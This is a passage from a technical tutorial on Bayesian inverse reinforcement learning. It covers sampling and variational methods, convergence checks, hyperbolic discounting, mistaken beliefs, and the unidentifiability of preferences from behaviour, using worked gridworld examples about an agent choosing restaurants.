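$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

This is the Bellman equation, the usual planning equation, rearranged. Since $Q$ is given here, each reward takes one short calculation. A planning program has to solve for all the $Q$ values together, because $Q$ is unknown and appears on both sides of the equation. For the donut lover, going up at the start is worth 2.5 and the best action at the junction is worth 2.7, so the two moves in between have a utility of 2.5 − 2.7 = −0.2 together.

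The program uses the action values to calculate the likelihood and the rewards to calculate the prior. It also multiplies by a determinant to correct for the equation stretching some regions of the space and squeezing others. Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving the determinant out made little difference. They replace the maximum with a smooth approximation so that the program can calculate the slope of the posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses this slope to propose distant candidates that are still probable, instead of moving one small step at a time.

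They timed the samplers on three gridworlds. Successive samples resemble each other, so the table gives the seconds needed for one effective sample, which carries as much information as an independent draw:

| Grid | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | ValueWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 6 × 6 | 9.00 | 4.18 | 0.71 |
| 12 × 12 | 246.43 | 18.44 | 0.77 |

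On the largest grid, ValueWalk is 320 times as fast as PolicyWalk. Better proposals account for a factor of about 13, and the reversed calculation accounts for a further factor of 24. A thousand effective samples would take ValueWalk 13 minutes and PolicyWalk nearly three days. Bajgar and colleagues compared the two methods' posteriors on the 3 × 3 grid and found no significant difference.

That grid has a goal worth 10 in one corner and a cell worth −30 that the agent avoids. The posterior allows the goal's reward to be slightly negative, but only if other cells are negative too. In that case, the agent goes to the goal to end the episode and stop losing reward. The hypothesis that Bob dislikes walking explains a trip to Donut South in much the same way. A single estimate, or a separate error bar for each cell, would not show this connection between the goal's reward and the other cells'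 rewards.

ValueWalk is most natural when every state or action has its own reward. If reward depends only on the state, Bajgar and colleagues sample one value per state so that the numbers of values and rewards match. If Bob's utilities are determined by three food values and a time cost, most sets of action values would imply utilities that those four numbers can't produce, so it is simpler to sample the four numbers directly and replan each time.

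*KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) avoids planning during sampling in a different way. The observer must already have demonstrations from other agents with known rewards. The method uses what agents with similar rewards did in similar situations to estimate how likely an action is under a candidate reward. On a 5 × 5 grid with 25 separate rewards, the posterior mean was highest in the correct corner but wrong in some other cells. On a 10 × 10 grid where the reward depended on only two weights, the method recovered their signs and relative sizes.

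### Fitting a simple distribution instead of sampling

Sampling becomes slow on larger problems. ValueWalk took between 2 and 19 hours on three simulated control tasks, including landing a spacecraft. Variational inference is faster because it replaces sampling with optimisation. It starts with a simple family of distributions, such as Gaussians, and adjusts the parameters until the distribution matches the posterior as closely as possible.

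AVRIL, an earlier variational method by Chan and van der Schaar (2021), trained in one to five minutes on the same control tasks. It keeps a distribution over rewards but only a single estimate of the action values, so it underestimates uncertainty. In August 2026, Bajgar and colleagues published Q-based Variational IRL, which fits a joint Gaussian to the action values and, like ValueWalk, derives the rewards from those values. The maximum of several Gaussian variables isn't Gaussian, so they approximate it by combining actions two at a time. They use another approximation for the average softmax probability.

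They tested the method on 100 random 8 × 8 gridworlds with five short demonstrations in each, using ValueWalk's samples as the reference:

| | ValueWalk | Q-based Variational IRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 89% | 90% | 52% |
| Distance from ValueWalk's posterior | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Return of the policy for the mean reward | 75 | 71 | −22 |

Returns are scaled so that random behaviour scores 0 and the best policy scores 100. AVRIL's intervals should contain the true reward 90% of the time but contain it only about half the time, and its policies do worse than random behaviour. The new method comes close to ValueWalk on every measure. The methods used the correct prior and $\alpha$, so the test measures how well they approximate the posterior, not how well they work when the model is wrong.

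Each run of the variational method took 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core. At its speed on the 12 × 12 grid, ValueWalk would produce roughly 150 to 1,200 effective samples in that time, so the variational method offers little advantage on grids of this size. It is more useful on problems that ValueWalk can't handle. Bajgar and colleagues trained it on the raw screen images of two Atari games, the first time a Bayesian IRL method had been trained on such images. It scored 19.7 at Pong and 701 at Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that gives no posterior.

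The same paper uses a small gridworld to show how an agent can use the posterior. The observer knows the reward of every cell except one, which lies on a short cut to the goal. After one demonstration, an agent that maximises the mean reward takes the short cut, which it values at 8.0, compared with 5.2 for going around. If the agent instead counts each reward as its mean minus two standard deviations, it values the short cut at only 2.7 and goes around.

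### Several reward functions at once

For paths from people with different tastes, *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (July 2026) uses Gibbs sampling, which updates one group of unknowns at a time while holding the others fixed. In each sweep, the program first reassigns every path to an existing type of agent or to a new one. A path is more likely to be assigned to a type that already has many paths and whose rewards explain that path well. The program then proposes a small change to each type's reward weights and accepts or rejects it by the same rule as PolicyWalk.

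The test used 20 simulated paths on a 10 × 10 grid with coloured objects. Half the paths came from agents who liked red and half from agents who liked blue. After 500 sweeps, which took 134 seconds, the sampler had sorted every path correctly. The baseline, maximum entropy IRL, fits one reward function to all agents, so it could not have separated the paths. With three types of agent, the sampler found the right number of types but assigned many paths to the wrong one, scoring 0.48 to 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

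The inferred rewards were less accurate than the sorting. In the two-type test, with both sets of weights scaled to length 1, the true and inferred weights were 1.355 apart on average, close to the 1.41 between two unrelated directions at right angles. Some of this error may be harmless, since different weights can produce the same behaviour, but the estimates are not a reliable guide to what each group values.

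Dividing the paths among eight processors made 100 sweeps 4.79 times as fast, but the sorting score fell from 0.80 to 0.14. Each processor adjusts its own copy of the weights, and the program treats two copies as the same type only if they agree to within $10^{-6}$, so small differences split one type into several. Updating the weights on a single processor should fix this, but that is untested, so the serial version is safer for now.

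### Using standard prediction tools

An observer who needs only one reward function can avoid both sampling and repeated planning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives a method, since named GenPQR, for agents who follow the log-sum-exp version of softmax. First, a classifier learns the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state. The observer then removes the remaining ambiguity by fixing the average reward in each state at some value $g(s)$, with the average taken over actions using chosen weights $\mu(a \mid s)$. The rest is a linear equation, which regression can solve approximately:

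$$Q(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) - g(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{a'}\mu(a' \mid s')\,Q(s',a')\Big],$$

$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a'}\mu(a' \mid s)\,Q(s,a') + g(s).$$

$Q$ is an intermediate quantity here, not the agent's action value. When Tom chooses between two restaurants, nothing follows the meal, so the expectation is zero. If he picks the Italian restaurant 73.1% of the time and we fix the French restaurant's utility at 0, the Italian restaurant's utility is log 0.731 − log 0.269 = 1, which is correct.

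The closest earlier method, DeepPQR, requires a reference action whose reward the observer knows in every state and which the agent takes often enough to study. GenPQR allows other ways of determining the rewards. In experiments with up to 20 actions, it recovered rewards more accurately than DeepPQR and was more stable when the agent rarely took the reference action.

The result depends on the chosen $g$ and $\mu$, but the difference in value between any two policies does not, as long as the transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same. Using $\log\pi$ as the reward gives this difference correctly. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* uses this to compute confidence intervals for such quantities without a prior. The intervals are reliable only with many independent paths and a reasonable chance of seeing every action, so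 they would not help after one walk by Bob.

### Which method to use

| Problem | One utility function is enough | Uncertainty matters |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about a million combinations | List them all | List them all |
| A few weights on a larger known map | MAP search | Sample the weights and replan |
| A separate reward for each of up to a few hundred cells | MAP search | ValueWalk |
| Continuous states or images | GenPQR, if there is plenty of data | Q-based Variational IRL |
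| Paths from several unknown types of agent | Serial Gibbs sampling | Serial Gibbs sampling, with several long runs |

The size limits are rough and depend on how long one planning run takes. Estimating uncertainty matters when a wrong guess could have serious consequences, when the observer can choose what to watch next, or when the observer has seen only a few paths. A single estimate is often enough if the observer has seen many paths and will only use the result to guide similar behaviour on the same map.

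### Signs that a sampler has not converged

A sampler always returns an answer, even if it has explored only a corner of the posterior. The basic check is to run several chains from different starting points and compare them. For long chains, a common statistic is

$$\hat R \approx \sqrt{\frac{W+B}{W}},$$

where $W$ is the average variance within a chain and $B$ is the variance of the chains' means. Suppose one chain puts the value of noodles around 1 and another around 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then $W$ is 0.25, $B$ is 2 and $\hat R$ is 3. It should be close to 1. In the ValueWalk test on the 3 × 3 grid, it was at most 1.01 for every reward.

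A low number of effective samples is another warning sign. Bajgar and colleagues collected a million samples from PolicyWalk on that grid, but only 1,000 from ValueWalk, because PolicyWalk's successive samples were so similar. The share of accepted proposals can help explain a low number. The sampler's steps are probably too large if it rejects nearly every proposal, and may be too small to move far if it accepts nearly every one.

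The Gibbs sampler's steps look too small. It changed each weight by about 0.01 per sweep, so after 500 sweeps a weight that the data barely affected would have moved only about 0.22 from its starting point, while the prior's standard deviation was 1. This may be one reason the inferred weights were so far from the true ones.

A chain can also settle in the wrong place for a long time. After 300 sweeps, the same sampler found three types of agent instead of two and sorted the paths poorly, with a score of 0.458. Raising the prior's weight on new types from 1 to 3 or 5 gave exactly the same result, but this is little reassurance because all these runs used the same random seed. The main experiment needed 500 sweeps to reach the correct answer.

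Several chains can agree because they have all missed the same peak, so it helps to test the sampler on a problem with few enough candidates to list. On Bob's map, with ten possible values for each food, there are 1,000 utility tables. The observer can compute the exact posterior probability of each table and check whether the sampler visits it with that frequency.

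## Agents with false beliefs or inconsistent preferences over time

When Bob walks past Donut South and eats at Donut North, the standard posterior at $\alpha = 1$ gives a probability of 0.70 that he prefers donuts, which would mean he chose carelessly at the first corner. But a Bob who prefers salad could take the same walk without any carelessness if he set out for Veg, reached the cell beside Donut North, smelled the donuts and gave in.

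Random softmax mistakes tend to average out over many evenings, but this Bob's mistake is systematic, so more data makes the observer's error worse. Each visit to Donut North multiplies the odds of the donut lover over the Veg lover by 3.7, so after five identical evenings the odds are about 650 to 1. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* describes Fred, who smokes every day, knows the health effects and has tried several times to quit. An observer who allows only for random error has to conclude that Fred simply likes smoking.

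### How a plan falls apart

Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day comes, a good number of them take the $100. Hyperbolic discounting accounts for this switch by multiplying a reward that is $t$ steps away by

$$\frac{1}{1+kt},$$

where $k$ sets how strongly the person discounts. With $k = 1$ and $t$ in days, the $110 is at first worth 110/32 = 3.44 and the $100 is worth 100/31 = 3.23. Thirty days later they are worth 55 and 100.

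Exponential discounting, the usual kind in reinforcement learning, never produces such a reversal. If each day of delay multiplies a reward by 0.95, the two sums are worth about $22 and $21 at the start and about $105 and $100 on the thirtieth day. The ratio stays the same, so the person sticks to the plan. A hyperbolic curve, by contrast, falls steeply at first and then flattens, so one extra day of delay matters a lot today and hardly at all a month ahead.

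To apply this to Bob, we give each restaurant two utilities, one on arrival and one a step later. Doughnuts give him +10 when he eats them and −10 afterwards, when he feels ill. The salad gives him −10 and then +20. Without discounting, doughnuts are worth 0 in total and Veg is worth 10. Let noodles be worth 0, set $k = 1$ and ignore the time cost for now. A restaurant $t$ moves away is then worth

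$$\text{doughnuts: } \frac{10}{1+t}-\frac{10}{2+t}, \qquad \text{Veg: } \frac{-10}{1+t}+\frac{20}{2+t}.$$

| Where Bob is | Donut South | Donut North | Veg, short route |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| At the junction | – | 0.50 | 1.19 |
| Beside Donut North | – | 1.67 | 1.50 |

At the start, Bob prefers Veg to either doughnut shop, so he goes up. He still prefers Veg at the junction. Beside Donut North, the pleasure of the doughnut is one step away and the unpleasant part of the salad is only three steps away, so he turns left. Restoring the time penalty of 0.1 per move changes none of these choices.

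The result is bad by any standard Bob might apply. If he was going to eat doughnuts, he should have gone to Donut South, and if he wanted salad, he should have kept walking. His behavior also depends on fairly precise numbers. With everything else fixed, he sets out for Veg and gives in only if the reward he gets after his salad, here +20, is between 14.25 and 20.83. Below that range he would go straight to Donut South, and above it he would resist the doughnuts.

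### Foreseeing the temptation

Bob's plan failed because he expected to keep valuing things as he did when he left work. Evans and colleagues call an agent that makes this mistake Naive, and one that correctly predicts its own later choices Sophisticated. The two types of agent can have the same utilities and discounting.

A sophisticated Bob knows that he will go into Donut North if he gets to it, so he can't reach Veg by the short route. With the usual limit of eight moves, his remaining options are Donut South at 0.33, Donut North at 0.24 and noodles at 0, so he goes to Donut South. The observer sees him walk directly to the nearest doughnut shop and would hardly guess that he prefers salad.

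If Bob has nine moves, he can avoid the doughnuts by taking the longer eastern street to Veg. At the start, that route is worth −10/10 + 20/11 = 0.82, well above the value of Donut South, so he takes it. A Bob who didn't discount would choose this detour only by mistake.

Evans and colleagues put both kinds of agent into one set of equations by adding a delay $d$, which counts how far ahead an imagined action lies:

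$$C(a \mid s,d) \propto e^{\alpha Q(s,a,d)}, \qquad Q(s,a,d) = \frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a',d+1)\big].$$

The two agents differ only in how they predict the next action $a'$. The naive agent draws it from $C(\cdot \mid s', d+1)$, as if his later self would still discount from today's standpoint. The sophisticated agent draws it from $C(\cdot \mid s', 0)$, which is how he will actually choose. At the start, naive Bob imagines himself beside Donut North four moves later and compares 0.24 for doughnuts with 0.97 for Veg. Sophisticated Bob uses the values he will have when he is there, 1.67 for doughnuts and 1.50 for Veg.

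### Adding discounting and beliefs to the candidates

An observer who wants to allow for these possibilities can treat them as further unknowns. So far, a candidate has been a utility function, sometimes with a value of $\alpha$. In *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, a candidate becomes a full description of an agent, $\theta = \langle U, \alpha, b_0, k, \nu, C\rangle$:

| Symbol | What it describes |
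|---|---|
| $U$ | The utility function |
| $\alpha$ | The noise parameter |
| $b_0$ | What the agent believes about the world at the start |
| $k$ | How strongly the agent discounts, with 0 for no discounting |
| $\nu$ | Whether the agent is naive or sophisticated |
| $C$ | How many steps ahead the agent looks |

(This $C$ is a number of steps, not the choice probability.) As before, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the softmax probability of each action:

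$$P(\theta \mid \text{path}) \propto P(\theta)\prod_{t} P(a_t \mid s_t, b_t, \theta).$$

The new term $b_t$ is what the agent believes at step $t$, after updating $b_0$ on everything it has seen so far. The delay $d$ doesn't appear because it matters only in the agent's planning and is zero when Bob actually chooses.

We can try this on the walk to Donut North. We keep a prior of one third on each favourite food, but split the Veg lover's third equally between the original Veg lover, who doesn't discount, and the naive Bob who gets tempted. The time cost is 0.1 again, and each Bob expects to carry out his plan without mistakes.

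| Candidate | Prior | Likelihood, $\alpha=1$ | Posterior, $\alpha=1$ | Likelihood, $\alpha=5$ | Posterior, $\alpha=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donut lover | 1/3 | 0.377 | 0.61 | 0.378 | 0.51 |
| Veg lover, no discounting | 1/6 | 0.103 | 0.08 | 0.0001 | below 0.001 |
| Veg lover, tempted | 1/6 | 0.274 | 0.22 | 0.736 | 0.49 |
| Noodle lover | 1/3 | 0.057 | 0.09 | 0.00003 | below 0.001 |

At $\alpha = 1$, adding the new candidate lowers the probability that Bob likes donuts best only moderately, from 0.70 to 0.61. At $\alpha = 5$, the donut lover had a probability of 0.9996 among the three original candidates, but now he is barely ahead. If Bob chooses fairly reliably, a donut lover would usually have stopped at the nearer branch, while a tempted Bob ends up at Donut North on about three evenings out of four.

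So leaving out one candidate was riskiest for the observer who was almost certain. Watching Bob on an evening when Donut North is closed would help decide between the two remaining candidates. At $\alpha = 5$, the donut lover then goes to Donut South almost every time, while the tempted Bob, with nothing to distract him on the way, sets out for Veg 95% of the time.

### When the agent is misinformed

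A false belief can also make a sensible person take an odd route. Suppose the noodle shop is closed tonight and Bob has nine moves. He turns right at the junction, reaches the corner above Noodle, and then goes up the eastern street to Veg. The sophisticated Bob takes the same detour, but this Bob may have wanted noodles, headed for the shop thinking it was open, and settled for a salad when he found it closed.

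Return to the three original candidates, at $\alpha = 1$ and with no discounting. If the observer assumes that Bob knew about the closure, Veg is his favourite with probability 0.62 and Noodle with probability 0.31. Now suppose that there was an even chance that he wrongly believed the shop to be open. The joint posterior is:

| Favourite | Knew it was closed | Thought it was open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
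| Veg | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Noodle | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Doughnuts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Noodles are now his most probable favourite, although he ended up eating salad. The observer's probability that he thought the shop was open has also risen, from 0.50 to 0.66, almost entirely because a noodle lover would rarely have gone that way if he thought it was closed. A Veg lover would be equally likely to take this walk with either belief, since he doesn't plan to eat at Noodle.

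Inferences about Bob's beliefs and his tastes depend on each other, so it's risky to settle one before the other. If an observer first decides what Bob believed, the inferred probability that he prefers noodles will be either 0.31 or 0.64, depending on that decision.

### The model and the human judges

In 2016, Evans and colleagues ran this kind of inference on a computer, treating utilities, beliefs, discounting, foresight and noise as unknown. They used two of Bob's walks, the one that ends at Donut North and the detour to Veg.

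For the walk to Donut North, assuming the agent knows the area and likes both branches equally, the program found that either his choices are very noisy or he is naive. If he is naive, he must value Veg more than doughnuts, or he wouldn't have set out for it, but not so much more that he could have resisted the doughnuts. The best explanations for the detour balance the strength of the discounting against the value of Veg, because an agent who valued Veg too little would have gone straight for doughnuts, and one who valued it very highly could have walked safely past them. When the noodle shop was closed and the agent might not have known it, the program also found another possible explanation, that he had wanted noodles.

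Their third case combined three evenings. The agent ate doughnuts on two of them, and took the detour and ate salad on the other. The program gave a 0.59 probability that he prefers Veg, which rose when they lowered the prior probability of high noise. Under a model without time inconsistency, the same evenings imply that he prefers doughnuts and that the detour was noise.

To find out whether such conclusions are reasonable, Evans and colleagues asked people to interpret the same walks. They ran three experiments:

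| | People | What they knew | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120, in two groups | The agent knows the area, and two earlier evenings suggest he prefers Veg | Rate four explanations from 1 to 3 |
| 2 | 31 for Donut North, 40 for the detour | Nothing about the agent's tastes or knowledge | Write an explanation |
| 3 | 50 | The three evenings | Say whether he prefers Veg or doughnuts |

In the first experiment, people rated temptation highest as an explanation for the walk to Donut North, and avoiding temptation highest for the detour, above alternatives such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk. The four explanations for each walk were the ones that people in a pilot study had most often come up with themselves, so the idea of temptation didn't come from the experimenters. But the two earlier evenings had already suggested that the walker preferred Veg, which makes temptation easier to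 think of.

The second experiment removed that hint. Evans and colleagues sorted the written explanations into temptation, false belief, preference and "other", and compared how often each appeared with how well the corresponding property of the agent explained the walk in their model. One person wrote of Donut North that "the temptation was too much to fight". But false beliefs and simple preferences, such as liking the second doughnut shop better, ranked above temptation in both the written explanations and the model. Temptation ranked lower in the model because it produces these walks only within a narrow range of utilities, like the one between 14.25 and 20.83 for Bob's salad, so most naive or sophisticated agents would have done something else.

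People and the model agreed on the three highest-scoring explanations for both walks. This is encouraging, but it isn't a very demanding test because the only other category was "other".

In the third experiment, 54% of people thought that the agent preferred Veg, close to the model's 0.59. Evans and colleagues call this a majority, but their 95% margin of error, seven percentage points, includes an even split. If each of the 50 people gave a single answer, the margin should be about 14 points. The result is still evidence against the view that people infer preferences by counting visits, because doughnuts led two to one in visits and nearly everyone should then have chosen them.

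The experiments compare the model's inferences with people's judgments, because the agent was a drawing on a map and had no real preferences to check them against. Evans and colleagues assume that people are good at inferring each other's motives in simple, familiar situations, which seems plausible for choosing restaurants. They also list finding other standards of comparison as a priority for further work.

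### Leaving work until the last day

The book's clearest numerical comparison involves an agent that has ten days to do a task. Working lowers the agent's utility by 1, and the reward for finishing comes one step later. Each day of waiting reduces that reward by 0.1. The observer sees the agent wait day after day and has to predict whether it will do the task at the last possible moment.

The book compares two models. In the first, the agent doesn't discount and makes only softmax errors. The second also allows for naive hyperbolic discounters with $k$ up to 4. Both infer the noise parameter and the reward, which is chosen from a list of values between 0.5 and 8. With two days left, the first model gives a probability of only 0.005 that the agent will do the work at the last minute, while the second gives about 0.2.

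The first model yields such a confident inference because it allows only two explanations for the waiting. An agent who cares about the task and chooses reliably would have worked on the first day. So either the task isn't worth the effort to him, or his choices are so noisy that he has missed a good option every day by chance. The second explanation becomes less likely with each day he waits.

Discounting offers a third explanation for the delay. Suppose an agent has a discount rate of $k = 2$ and the reward starts at 4. On the first day, working immediately is worth −1 + 4/3 = 0.33, while working tomorrow is worth −1/3 + 3.9/5 = 0.45, so the agent decides to wait. The next day it makes the same comparison and puts the work off again. By the last day, after eight days of waiting, the reward has shrunk to 3.2 and working is worth −1 + 3.2/3 = 0.07. The agent then does the work because this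 is still better than not working at all.

The wider model's figure is only 0.2 because the model includes agents who don't discount and don't care about the task, and others who discount so heavily that they won't work even on the last day. Both types are consistent with everything the observer has seen so far.

When the agent finishes on the last day, the first model's estimates change drastically. He now appears extremely noisy and seems to value the reward far above the disutility of the work. In the wider model, the estimate of the reward rises and the estimate of the noise hardly changes.

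The book applies the same idea to agents who look only a few steps ahead. At each turn, an agent can choose chocolate, which he already knows, or a new option that has a 0.3 probability of always giving champagne and otherwise always gives nothing. Champagne is worth 20 to him. He chooses chocolate. If he plans over two turns, this makes sense only if chocolate is worth more than 9.2 to him. Over ten turns the threshold is 16.2, because he would benefit from a lucky discovery for longer. An observer who assumes he plans for the whole game therefore infers a stronger taste for chocolate when the game is longer. But if the agent considers only the next turn, the threshold is 6 however long the game is.

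### Wrong beliefs about how moves work

People can be wrong about what their actions will do, as well as about the state of the world, such as whether a restaurant is closed. Suppose that Alice, the hiker, sets off along the edge of the steep hill without realising that the ground is wet. The observer knows that it is wet and assumes that she does too. On wet ground, the short route has about an 18% chance of a fall, and being shorter adds only 0.4 to her utility. To explain her choice, the observer has to conclude that a fall would lower her utility by at most about 2, when the real figure is nearly 20.

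Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You’re Going?*, deal with this by inferring the rules that a person has in mind. Their method has two stages. First they watch the person do several tasks with known rewards, and look for the beliefs about moves that make the person's actions most likely. Then they use those beliefs to infer the reward in a new task. If $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the person expects action $a$ to lead to $s'$, and $R_i$ is the known reward in task $i$, the action values must satisfy

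$$Q_i(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\big[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\big],$$

where $V_i$ is the log-sum-exp value. This is the ordinary planning equation with the person's beliefs in place of the true rules. The task rewards differ, but $T$ is the same throughout.

Using several tasks is important because with only one, the observer could explain any behaviour by supposing that the person expects every action to lead straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues also try a prior under which the person expects each action to do something that is really possible, such as expecting "left" to move them up. In their gridworld, the inferred beliefs became more accurate as they added tasks, and the prior helped when the simulated person's beliefs were close to the truth.

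They then tried to infer rewards from a simulated gridworld user with badly mistaken beliefs. Maximum causal entropy IRL failed under the assumption that the user knew the real rules, but recovered accurate rewards when given the beliefs inferred in the first stage. A method that estimated beliefs and rewards together, without the tasks with known rewards, did better than random behaviour but much worse than the two-stage method.

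Reddy and colleagues also tested the idea on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The inferred beliefs matched a slower game than the real one, in which their actions would have made more sense. A program then used these beliefs to infer where each player was trying to go, and took the action that would lead there in the real game. With this help, players made significantly more successful landings and crashed less. Their average agreement with the statement "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

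This shows that the inferred beliefs were useful, but it is weaker evidence that the players held them. Nobody can check the inferred beliefs against a player's actual beliefs. A player who understood the physics perfectly but reacted too slowly might also look like someone who expected a slower game. Reddy and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that people know the real rules but plan with simpler ones to save effort.

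Their method also assumes that the person's beliefs stay fixed. This suits someone who has practised for a while and still finds the controls awkward, but not a beginner, whose beliefs change during the observation. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer watching someone who is still learning to act well. They consider learners whose average shortfall shrinks to zero over time and learners who gradually approach softmax choice. For each case, they prove either that particular inference methods have guarantees or that no such guarantee is possible.

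### What the wider models cost

The number of candidates grows quickly. With three possible values for each of the three foods, there are 27 utility tables. Giving each food separate utilities on arrival and afterwards raises this to 729. Combining these tables with five discount rates, two kinds of foresight and five values of $\alpha$ gives 36,450 candidates, and including ten possible degrees of belief that Noodle is open gives 364,500.

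Planning for each candidate also takes longer. A discounting agent needs a separate value for each combination of cell and delay, and an uncertain agent has to plan for everything it might learn on the way. If each of Bob's four restaurants may be open or closed, he starts with 16 possible situations. A computer can handle 16, but the book notes that planning time under uncertainty can grow exponentially or worse with the size of the problem.

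The greater difficulty is that more explanations now fit the same behaviour. A single walk to Donut North could mean that Bob likes doughnuts and was careless, that he prefers that branch, that he had never heard of the other one, or that he wanted salad and was tempted on the way. These explanations call for different advice. If Bob was careless, he would benefit from directions to Donut South, but if he wanted salad, he would be better served by a route that avoids doughnuts.

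Watching Bob for more evenings on the same map won't necessarily resolve the ambiguity. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that an observer generally can't learn enough about a hyperbolic discounter's rewards from behaviour alone to determine the best policy for them. This ambiguity is worse than that of potential shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The observer needs something more, such as a prior that makes extreme discounting improbable, tasks with known rewards, or a conversation with Bob. Reddy and colleagues connect the poor results of joint estimation with a theorem by Armstrong and Mindermann on the difficulty of inferring rationality and rewards together.

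No amount of data would settle which of an agent's conflicting preferences are its real ones. Evans and colleagues take the undiscounted utilities to be what the agent really prefers, so Bob prefers Veg, by 10 to 0. Most people would probably agree in the case of Fred, who says that he wants to quit. This choice is less obviously right for someone who occasionally gives in to a doughnut and doesn't regret it. An observer who uses the undiscounted total to advise Bob favors the preferences he had when he left work over the ones he has outside the doughnut shop.

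## When the way the agent errs is unknown

An observer can explain Bob's walk by temptation only if they have thought of temptation, and people err in more ways than anyone has modelled. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that an observer who tries to infer both a person's errors and their utilities, without a fixed list of possible errors, can't separate them from behaviour alone. They also argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

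One approach models a person as a utility function and a planner, which is any rule that takes a utility function and returns a policy. Perfect choice, softmax choice and naive hyperbolic discounting are all planners. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the utility function and the planner from it.

### A street with two cells

Suppose Bob's street has just two cells, A and B, with a noodle shop in B. At every step he can stay where he is or move to the other cell, and the walk never ends. The observer has watched long enough to know his policy exactly: in A he moves, and in B he stays. All of these explanations fit:

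| Explanation | Planner | Utility function |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Maximises total utility | 1 for each step that ends in B |
| Anti-rational | Minimises total utility | −1 for each step that ends in B |
| Indifferent | Ignores utility, moves in A and stays in B | 0 for everything |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate utility | 1 for moving in A or staying in B, otherwise 0 |
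| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate utility | −1 for moving in A or staying in B, otherwise 0 |

The anti-rational Bob hates the noodle shop and always does what is worst for him. A person could behave the same way by mistake, for example a video-game player who wants to be in A but has mixed up the "stay" and "move" buttons.

In fact, every utility function fits, because a planner can ignore it. Suppose the observer considers only three utility functions, which say that Bob likes A, likes B, or doesn't care. A planner assigns a policy to each utility function, so with four possible policies there are 4³ = 64 planners. Whichever utility function is true, 16 of the 64 produce the policy Bob follows. If all planners are equally probable, the likelihood is 1/4 for each utility function, and the posterior equals the prior.

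A second map can help with the ambiguities discussed earlier, but it can't show whether Bob is rational and likes noodles or anti-rational and hates them. In either case, he will seek out the noodle shop on any map. Similarly, in the softmax model, Bob's choice probabilities stay the same if α and all the utilities change sign, provided he expects his later choices to follow the new α too. Observers rule out this possibility by assuming that α is positive, usually without saying so.

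The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to help Bob. Suppose a friend can take him to either cell and leave him there. B is the best choice if Bob is rational and the worst if he is anti-rational. In either case, choosing by coin toss loses on average half the difference in utility between the two cells, and no other plan guarantees a smaller loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this bound from Everitt and colleagues (2017), which says that whatever the helper does, some utility function makes it at least half as bad as the worst possible policy.

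### Why simplicity doesn't single out the intended explanation

Scientists often face many theories that fit the data and choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Their argument has four steps:

1. Given any planner and utility function that fit, a few more lines of code can run the planner and print the policy. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
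2. Given the policy, a few lines of code can build the indifferent, greedy or anti-greedy explanation. These are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the utility function takes very little code, so an explanation and its opposite have similar complexity.
4. The explanation that people would consider reasonable contains information that is not in the policy, so it is more complex than the degenerate ones.

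The second step can be written as

$$K(\text{degenerate explanation}) \le K(p,U) + c$$

for every planner $p$ and utility function $U$ that fit, where $c$ is a small constant.

On the two-cell street, the rational explanation is also very short, so the fourth step is weak there. But suppose Bob stays in A on Mondays. A description of the policy must now include the words "except on Mondays". The reasonable explanation must include them too, and must also classify the exception as a mistake, a habit or a dislike of noodles on Mondays. For a real person, the explanation would have to classify every bias this way. For example, people bid differently for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation has to specify how much of each bid is bias.

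A simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit in its program. If classifying Bob's errors takes 30 extra bits, the reasonable explanation starts at odds of about a billion to one against. Watching him can't improve those odds because both explanations predict his behaviour perfectly.

### Replies to the argument

The first three steps are close to a proof, but the fourth is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by noting that people disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, and that some change their minds after hearing an argument. They add that thousands of years of work on human rationality have not produced a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour. These points make the conjecture plausible, but someone could still find a short theory of human error.

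Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the programming language. A language could be designed so that the reasonable explanation is the single character "0". Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the claim to languages in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Even then, explanations of "similar complexity" could differ by ten bits, which is enough to make one about a thousand times as probable as its opposite. But the difference need not favour the right explanation, because "find the largest" and "find the smallest" take about the same amount of code.

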